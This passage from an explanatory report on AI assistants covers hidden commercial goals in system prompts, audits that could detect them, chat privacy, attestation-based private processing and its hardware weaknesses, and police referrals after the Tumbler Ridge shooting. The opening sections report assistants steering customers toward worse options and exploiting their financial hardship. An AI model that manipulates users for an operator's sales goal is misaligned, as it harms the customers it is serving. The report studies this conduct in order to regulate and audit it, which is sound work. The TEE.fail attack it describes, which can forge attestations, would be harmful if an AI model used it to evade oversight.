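These differences justify a stricter rule about sales methods more than a ban on sales targets. European consumer law already prohibits traders from knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement, whether or not the seller is human. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that exploit someone's social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A court might not consider a $270 loss significant. A rule without this threshold would still let the airline praise its voucher, but would stop it from using a customer's poverty to sell it.

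### Publishing the system prompt

If companies had to publish their system prompts, anyone could check them for sales goals. Anthropic and xAI already publish prompts for some of their own chat products. Businesses object that public prompts would help attackers and rivals. The security concern is weak, since OWASP already advises against relying on a secret prompt for protection. The commercial concern is more reasonable, because a prompt may state the largest discount the assistant can offer, and customers would then ask for it.

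The more serious objection is that publishing prompts might not help customers, since few would read one before asking about a refund. Aguirre and colleagues expect disclosures to end up buried in terms of use or so common that people dismiss them. A short notice that the assistant has instructions to recommend the voucher would at least let customers know which advice to trust less, unlike the general warning about the bank. But Greubel and colleagues cite another experiment in which explicit sponsorship labels didn't significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence.

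Disclosure to an auditor is more promising. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms which host assistants could make operators register their commercial goals, so that an investigator could look up a goal instead of inferring it from the conversation. A dishonest operator could leave its goal off the register or train it into the model, and an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no platform to register with. But a false entry would be evidence of intent, which investigators lack when a goal is hidden.

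### Outside audits

Fabian Herweg, who co-wrote the study of the fund experiment, wants providers to be required to align their AI advice with customers' interests, with monitoring and audits to check that they do, according to the University of Bayreuth. Besides reading old conversations, an auditor could pose as a customer and put the same questions to the company's assistant and to the underlying model without the company's prompt. The open-weight models pushed the worse option in 26% of replies with a hidden goal and 14% without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the auditor would need about 165 replies each from the assistant and the bare model. The auditor would not need to see the company's prompt, but would have to know which model the company uses.

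The developer that hosts the model could most easily check for hidden sales goals, because both the system prompt and the replies pass through its machines. But the companies it would be checking pay for its service, so it has a motive not to check thoroughly.

The main objection to audits is that they can make innocent companies look guilty. An assistant may sometimes exploit a customer's worries even if its prompt contains no sales goal, so a regulator that punishes intent would have to prove where the behavior came from. The law could avoid this problem by holding companies responsible for what their assistants tell customers, whatever the prompt contains. A Canadian tribunal did this in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered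 the airline to pay.

That case concerned a false statement, so a lawmaker would have to extend the principle to advice that is accurate but exploitative. Some companies would then have to pay when their assistant pushed customers toward a worse option without being told to. But companies choose which model they use, and models differ in how often they do this. Without any sales goal, GPT-5.4-mini pushed the worse option in 2% of replies, compared with 16% for Gemini-3-Flash. A company that had to pay for these replies would have a reason to ask how often a model produces them before choosing a supplier.

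## Chat records: who can read what users tell an AI system

The airline customer in the previous section revealed one private fact, that money was tight. Someone who talks to an AI assistant every day may tell it about an illness, a debt and a failing marriage, and the assistant's owner usually keeps a record of the conversations. The user wants that record to stay private, but the owner has its own uses for it, and litigants, police officers and people the user threatens sometimes have good reasons to want it too.

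### Where a message goes

A message to a typical assistant takes this route:

1. The app encrypts the message and sends it over the internet. The phone company can see which service the user is contacting, but not the words.
2. The owner's server decrypts the message.
3. Software adds the system prompt, the earlier conversation and anything the service remembers about the user. A filter checks for prohibited requests.
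4. The model processes the text and writes a reply, often on machines that the owner rents from a cloud company. If it searches the web or uses another tool, part of the conversation may go to that tool's owner.
5. The server encrypts the reply, sends it back and stores both sides of the conversation.

Encryption in transit protects a message only between its two ends. When two friends use WhatsApp, the ends are their phones, so WhatsApp can't read the messages it carries. When someone writes to an AI assistant, one end is the company's server, so the company can read the message. Companies also encrypt stored chats, which protects the chats if someone steals a disk, but the companies hold the keys and can still read them.

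Software does most of the reading of users' chats, but employees and contractors also read some to rate answers or investigate abuse. Google tells users of its Gemini app that human reviewers see some conversations and that it keeps the reviewed ones for up to three years. When someone uses a shop's or airline's chat window, the company and the AI developer may each have a copy of the conversation.

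In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper can often tell what an encrypted conversation is about from the size and timing of the replies. This works because a model sends its answer a few words at a time. Several companies then added random padding to the replies.

### Why the owner keeps a copy

Owners give several reasons for keeping chats, and some of them require much less than a readable transcript.

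| Purpose | What the owner needs |
|---|---|
| Showing users their past chats | Stored text, which could be under a key that only the user holds |
| Training models | Readable text from many chats, but not users' names |
| Advertising | The topics a user discusses, linked to their account |
| Billing | The amount of text processed, not the text |
| Safety checks | Readable text, and the account if the owner wants to ban someone |
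| Legal duties | Whatever a law or court order specifies |

Training gives the owner a strong reason to keep chats for a long time. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had joined them that year, when it began asking its consumer users to allow training, with the switch already set to "on". It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for five years instead of 30 days. Users get better models, but each gains almost nothing from their own contribution and bears the whole risk of a leak.

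### Meta's ads

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Users can adjust their ad settings, but they can't use Meta AI without having their chats used this way.

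Meta excluded some topics from advertising, including religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and trade union membership. It uses WhatsApp users' chats with Meta AI only if the users have linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts. The exclusions limit what Meta does with a chat, but its software still has to read the chat to detect an excluded topic such as health. The boundary of a topic is also hard to draw, since a request for sugar-free recipes may come from someone who has just learned that they have diabetes.

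The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, which have stricter privacy laws than the United States. American privacy and consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop it, but the change took effect on schedule. This pattern, like xAI's country-by-country limits on Grok, suggests that the law influenced the design more than users' wishes did.

Meta has a large incentive to use chats for advertising, even though the gain per user is small. It earned roughly $196 billion from advertising in 2025. If using chats raised that revenue by 1%, Meta would gain about $2 billion a year, or about $2 for each of Meta AI's billion monthly users. Many people would pay $2 a year to keep their chats out of advertising, but Meta doesn't offer them that choice.

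### Records that a newspaper could demand

A company that promises not to sell chats may still have to hand them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models, and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced them. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but under the order it kept deleted chats without users' agreement.

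The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing. A court can't order a company to preserve a record it never makes. These customers had the bargaining power to insist that OpenAI store nothing, but subscribers paying $20 a month didn't.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025. The newspapers then sought a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Wang ordered it to produce them all, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. One reason was that even chats that don't reproduce any articles can matter to OpenAI's fair use defense, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. Stein also noted that users had given their chats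 to OpenAI voluntarily.

Removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters tracked down a woman in Georgia from her searches. The risk is lower with the ChatGPT sample, since only the lawyers and experts in the case may see it. OpenAI's privacy argument was reasonable, but the company also had an interest in keeping evidence from the Times, its opponent in the case.

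Governments also ask for chats. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. The number of requests nearly doubled to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. These numbers are tiny for a service with over a billion users, but they will probably grow as investigators learn what people tell chatbots.

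### Keeping the owner out

The simplest way to keep chats from the owner is to run the model on the user's own device, but the device's memory limits the model's size. A model with 3 billion parameters, about the size that Apple runs on its phones, needs 1.5 gigabytes if each parameter takes four bits. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes, dozens of times the working memory of a phone. Small models are good enough to summarise an email, but people who want the best answers have to use a model in a data centre.

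Methods exist that let a data centre compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for large models. Three big companies have instead built systems that decrypt users' messages only inside protected hardware, which is supposed to keep out even the companies' own staff.

| System | Announced | Early uses |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | June 2024 | Requests too demanding for the model on the phone |
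| WhatsApp's Private Processing | April 2025 | Summaries of unread messages, writing suggestions |
| Google's Private AI Compute | November 2025 | Some features of Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings |

All three rely on remote attestation, which the first section introduced. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
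2. When the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the protected hardware.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the software's fingerprint and the server's public key.
5. The user's phone checks the signature. It also checks that the fingerprint appears in a public log of approved software.
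6. The phone encrypts the message with the server's public key, so that only the protected software can decrypt it.
7. The server replies and deletes the message.

The public log stops the owner from secretly sending one person's messages to a version of the software that keeps copies. The phone would not send anything to a version missing from the log, and outside researchers could inspect any version listed there. Apple publishes the software for each release for researchers to examine, and it offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

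These systems also hide who is asking. The phone sends its request through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the user's internet address but can't read the message, while the server can read the message but doesn't receive the address. A corrupt employee who broke into one of 10,000 identical servers might see one request in 10,000, but couldn't choose whose requests to see.

### What the user still has to trust

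Attestation reduces the number of parties a user has to trust, but several remain. The chip's maker could leak its keys. The relay's operator could share its records with the AI's owner. The published software might contain an unnoticed flaw. And the app that checks the proof usually comes from the company being checked, so a WhatsApp user relies on Meta's app to verify Meta's server.

In 2025, the security company NCC Group examined Google's system and found that the timing of requests through the relay might reveal who had sent them. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once.

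The protected hardware has a more basic weakness, which is that someone with physical access to a server can sometimes extract its secret keys. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that does this to recent Intel and AMD chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. In some cases the extracted keys included those that sign attestations, which anyone could use to make an untrustworthy server appear trustworthy. Another team, led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, defeated the protections on older chips with a device that cost about $50. Neither team tested Apple's, Google's or WhatsApp's services, and Apple designs its own chips.

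The weakness arose partly because chip makers had dropped some checks on the contents of memory so that they could protect much larger amounts of it at high speed, as cloud customers wanted. Intel and AMD responded that they don't promise their products will stop attackers with physical access. That limit is sensible for a business that rents a server and mainly fears other tenants, but it excludes the most important adversary for a user who wants protection from the data centre's owner. Guards, cameras and sealed machines can help prevent physical attacks, but the owner supplies them.

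These designs are still a large improvement over ordinary chat services. An owner that wanted to read private chats would have to tamper with machines in its own building and hope that no employee revealed it, whereas the owner of an ordinary service can read its users' chats with a database query. A court or a hacker could also obtain much less data.

Each company's business shapes which data it protects. Apple earns most of its money from devices and uses privacy to sell them. WhatsApp had promised its users that nobody else could read their messages, so Meta could hardly offer AI summaries without something like Private Processing. Meta made no such promise about ordinary conversations with Meta AI, and it uses them to help choose ads. Google likewise built Private AI Compute for data that used to stay on the phone, while reviewers can still read ordinary Gemini chats. Both Meta and Google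 know how to build systems that stop them from reading users' data, and they do so where reading it would lose them customers.

A few smaller companies charge users for this protection. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, launched an assistant called Confer that runs on attested hardware and costs about $35 a month for full use. That is much more than a basic ChatGPT subscription, so it will appeal mostly to people who already worry about privacy.

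### When attestation guarded the computer against its buyer

Remote attestation was controversial long before anyone used it to protect chats. In 1999 Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and Compaq formed an alliance to build "trusted computing" into PCs, and in 2002 Microsoft announced a related project called Palladium. The companies said trusted computing would protect people from viruses and theft. Critics saw that record companies and software makers could also use it to restrict what people did with the PCs they had bought.

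The steps were nearly the same as those above, with the roles reversed. A music shop's server would require proof of which software the customer's PC was running, and would send the key to the song only if it was an approved player. If the customer had altered the player to make copies, the fingerprint would change and the server would withhold the key. Ross Anderson, who compared the cash-machine disputes in the second section, warned that a company could use the same method to stop customers from opening their own documents in a rival's program. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing".

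In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise. He accepted most of the design, including the parts that help people detect viruses on their own machines, but he wanted an "owner override" that would let a PC's owner deliberately send a false attestation. The override would require someone at the keyboard, so a virus couldn't use it. For example, a customer could tell a website that they were running the browser it required while running a different one.

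The same override would defeat the privacy protection in Private Cloud Compute, because Apple owns the machine and could send the user's phone a false attestation and keep the messages. Attestation protects whoever receives the proof from whoever controls the machine. People who opposed attestation on their PCs can consistently support it in a data centre, because in both cases they are siding with the user against a company.

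Both uses exist today. Many banking apps won't run on phones whose owners have altered the operating system. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on protected hardware in customers' own data centres. This keeps Google from seeing the customer's questions and the customer from copying the model. A developer could use the same technique to put a monitoring filter on a user's laptop and prevent the assistant from working without it.

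### Tumbler Ridge

Keeping chats private from the AI system's owner can endanger others when a user is planning to hurt someone. On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Next Web (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

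In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web, which credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate. The company banned the account and told nobody. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name.

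O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that, based on what the company could see in June, it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened the threshold, so that a user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time. It would have referred the account under the new criteria.

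O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts on the new criteria "several months ago". If the criteria were in place before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and might have reported this one in time. She didn't say whether OpenAI had tried this. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, since the police would have had to find grounds to act eight months before it happened.

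OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The Logic reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort" and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026).

The reason for OpenAI's silence is in dispute, and no court has ruled on it. Families of seven victims sued in April, and thirty people who were at the school sued in September. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the September plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's public relations team of overruling its safety investigators. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of the public relations team had taken part, and denied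 that public relations had played any role.

British Columbia also sued OpenAI, in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI had told the police about the second account and may have legal grounds for refusing the province, but as in the Tesla case, the defendant holds much of the evidence.

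### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how the figure compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of those numbers.

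OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a chat can lead to a police referral. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff review flagged chats in context and dismiss them, ban the user or pass the chats on for deeper investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

OpenAI has also announced that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. These measures don't require anyone to contact the police, but they may drive a dangerous person to a service that doesn't monitor chats for warning signs.

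Canada has no settled rule yet. Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). After news reports in September suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. The Canadian Press couldn't establish whether he meant this bill or a new one.

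### The case for reporting

The people at the school had no relationship with OpenAI and no way to protect themselves from what one of its users was planning. OpenAI was perhaps the only organisation that had read her chats. If a company already scans conversations to protect itself, its argument that privacy forbids it from warning a potential victim is weak.

Medicine has a precedent. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held in the Tarasoff case that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Therapy stays confidential in almost every other respect.

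Where no law requires a company to report a threat, the company alone decides whether to do so, and its incentives favour silence. A report takes staff time and may frighten customers, while strangers bear most of the harm from a missed threat. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine these companies' safety systems.

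A legal duty changes how companies behave. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find on their services. OpenAI's transparency page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, several hundred times its quarterly number of violence referrals. The legal duty explains only part of the gap, because the two crimes differ greatly in frequency and one user can generate many reports.

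### The case against

Most people who write about killing someone will never do it. They may be angry, frightened, writing a novel or asking about the news. Suppose 500 of a billion users are planning a serious attack. A filter catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, which produces 400 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. If human reviewers then pass on 80% of the real cases and 0.5% of the false ones, the police receive 320 reports about dangerous people and 500 about harmless ones.

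OpenAI's threshold must be much stricter than that, since it made only about one referral for every five million users in the third quarter. Even so, if half of its referrals concerned harmless people, police would visit about 400 harmless people a year, and a visit can turn violent or lead to someone losing their job.

Rijo describes a case in Brazil that shows how hard these reports can be to judge. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts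 questioned the value of such messages without their full context. If the chats showed a real plan, the referral may have saved the boy's life. A court also needs ChatGPT's replies to tell whether the man was describing a plan, a fear or a story that the model had helped to develop.

Reporting may also stop people from seeking help. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them presumably tell a chatbot because they can't face telling a person. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI's policy in 2025 was not to refer self-harm cases to the police automatically, to protect users' privacy. But a frightened user may not know how the company distinguishes self-harm from a threat to others.

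The best evidence of this danger comes from therapy. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted laws like the Tarasoff rule. He found that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped mentioning violent thoughts or therapists avoided patients who had them. Such a study can't fully account for other differences between states, and findings about therapists may not apply to chatbots. Still, the result suggests that a reporting rule can cause deaths as well as prevent them.

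If a rule makes a company pay large damages for every missed attack but nothing for a false report, the company will over-report, as banks do, and flag almost anyone who sounds angry. The police would then have to find the dangerous people among many more reports. A better rule would limit reports to serious threats against others, require a trained person to review the whole conversation, and make the company publish how many of its reports turned out to be justified.

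### Can a private system detect misuse?

Private processing prevents anyone at the company from reading chats, which makes it harder to notice a user like Van Rootselaar. Detection involves three separate tasks (refusing a request, banning a user and reporting a threat), and private processing makes some of them much harder than others.

Refusal is the easiest to combine with privacy. The owner can run its filter inside the protected hardware, next to the model. The filter reads the message, blocks a dangerous answer or ends the chat, and sends nothing out. Users can confirm through attestation that the filter doesn't keep copies. The owner can't study the filter's mistakes, so the filter will probably improve more slowly.

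Bans are harder to enforce because these systems are designed to hide who is asking. Cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials that let a service block a misbehaving user without learning who they are. The user's device proves that its credential isn't on the blocked list and reveals nothing else. But someone who can get a second credential can come back, as Van Rootselaar did with a second account. Preventing that requires tying credentials to something scarce, such as a phone or an identity document, which many users would dislike.

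Reporting rules out complete secrecy, because someone outside has to learn what the user wrote. The owner could have the filter release a conversation to human reviewers only if it finds signs of a serious threat. In November 2025, during its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI said it planned something similar. It would encrypt chats so that nobody else, including OpenAI, could read them, while automated systems looked for safety problems and passed only the most serious to a small team.

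Such an exit would protect nearly everyone's chats if it stayed narrow. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If an exit released one message in a million, no person would read the other 99.9999%, but reviewers would still receive about 2,500 messages a day and would need the surrounding conversation to understand each one.

An exit built to release some chats could later be used to release others. A government could demand chats about protests or abortion, and the owner could use the exit for advertising. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos on people's phones for known child abuse images before the photos reached its servers. Security researchers, including Anderson and Bruce Schneier, argued that any such scanner could be used to search for other material. Apple dropped the plan the following year.

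Attestation offers a partial solution that Apple's critics didn't have for phones. If the filter's fingerprint is in the public log, the owner can't make the filter let more messages out without logging a new version. But publishing the filter itself would let an attacker test messages against it until none were flagged. The owner could instead publish only the fingerprint and have an independent body inspect the filter in secret and sign each approved version. Phones would then send messages only to servers running an approved version. Users would have to trust that body, and someone other than the owner would need to appoint and pay it.
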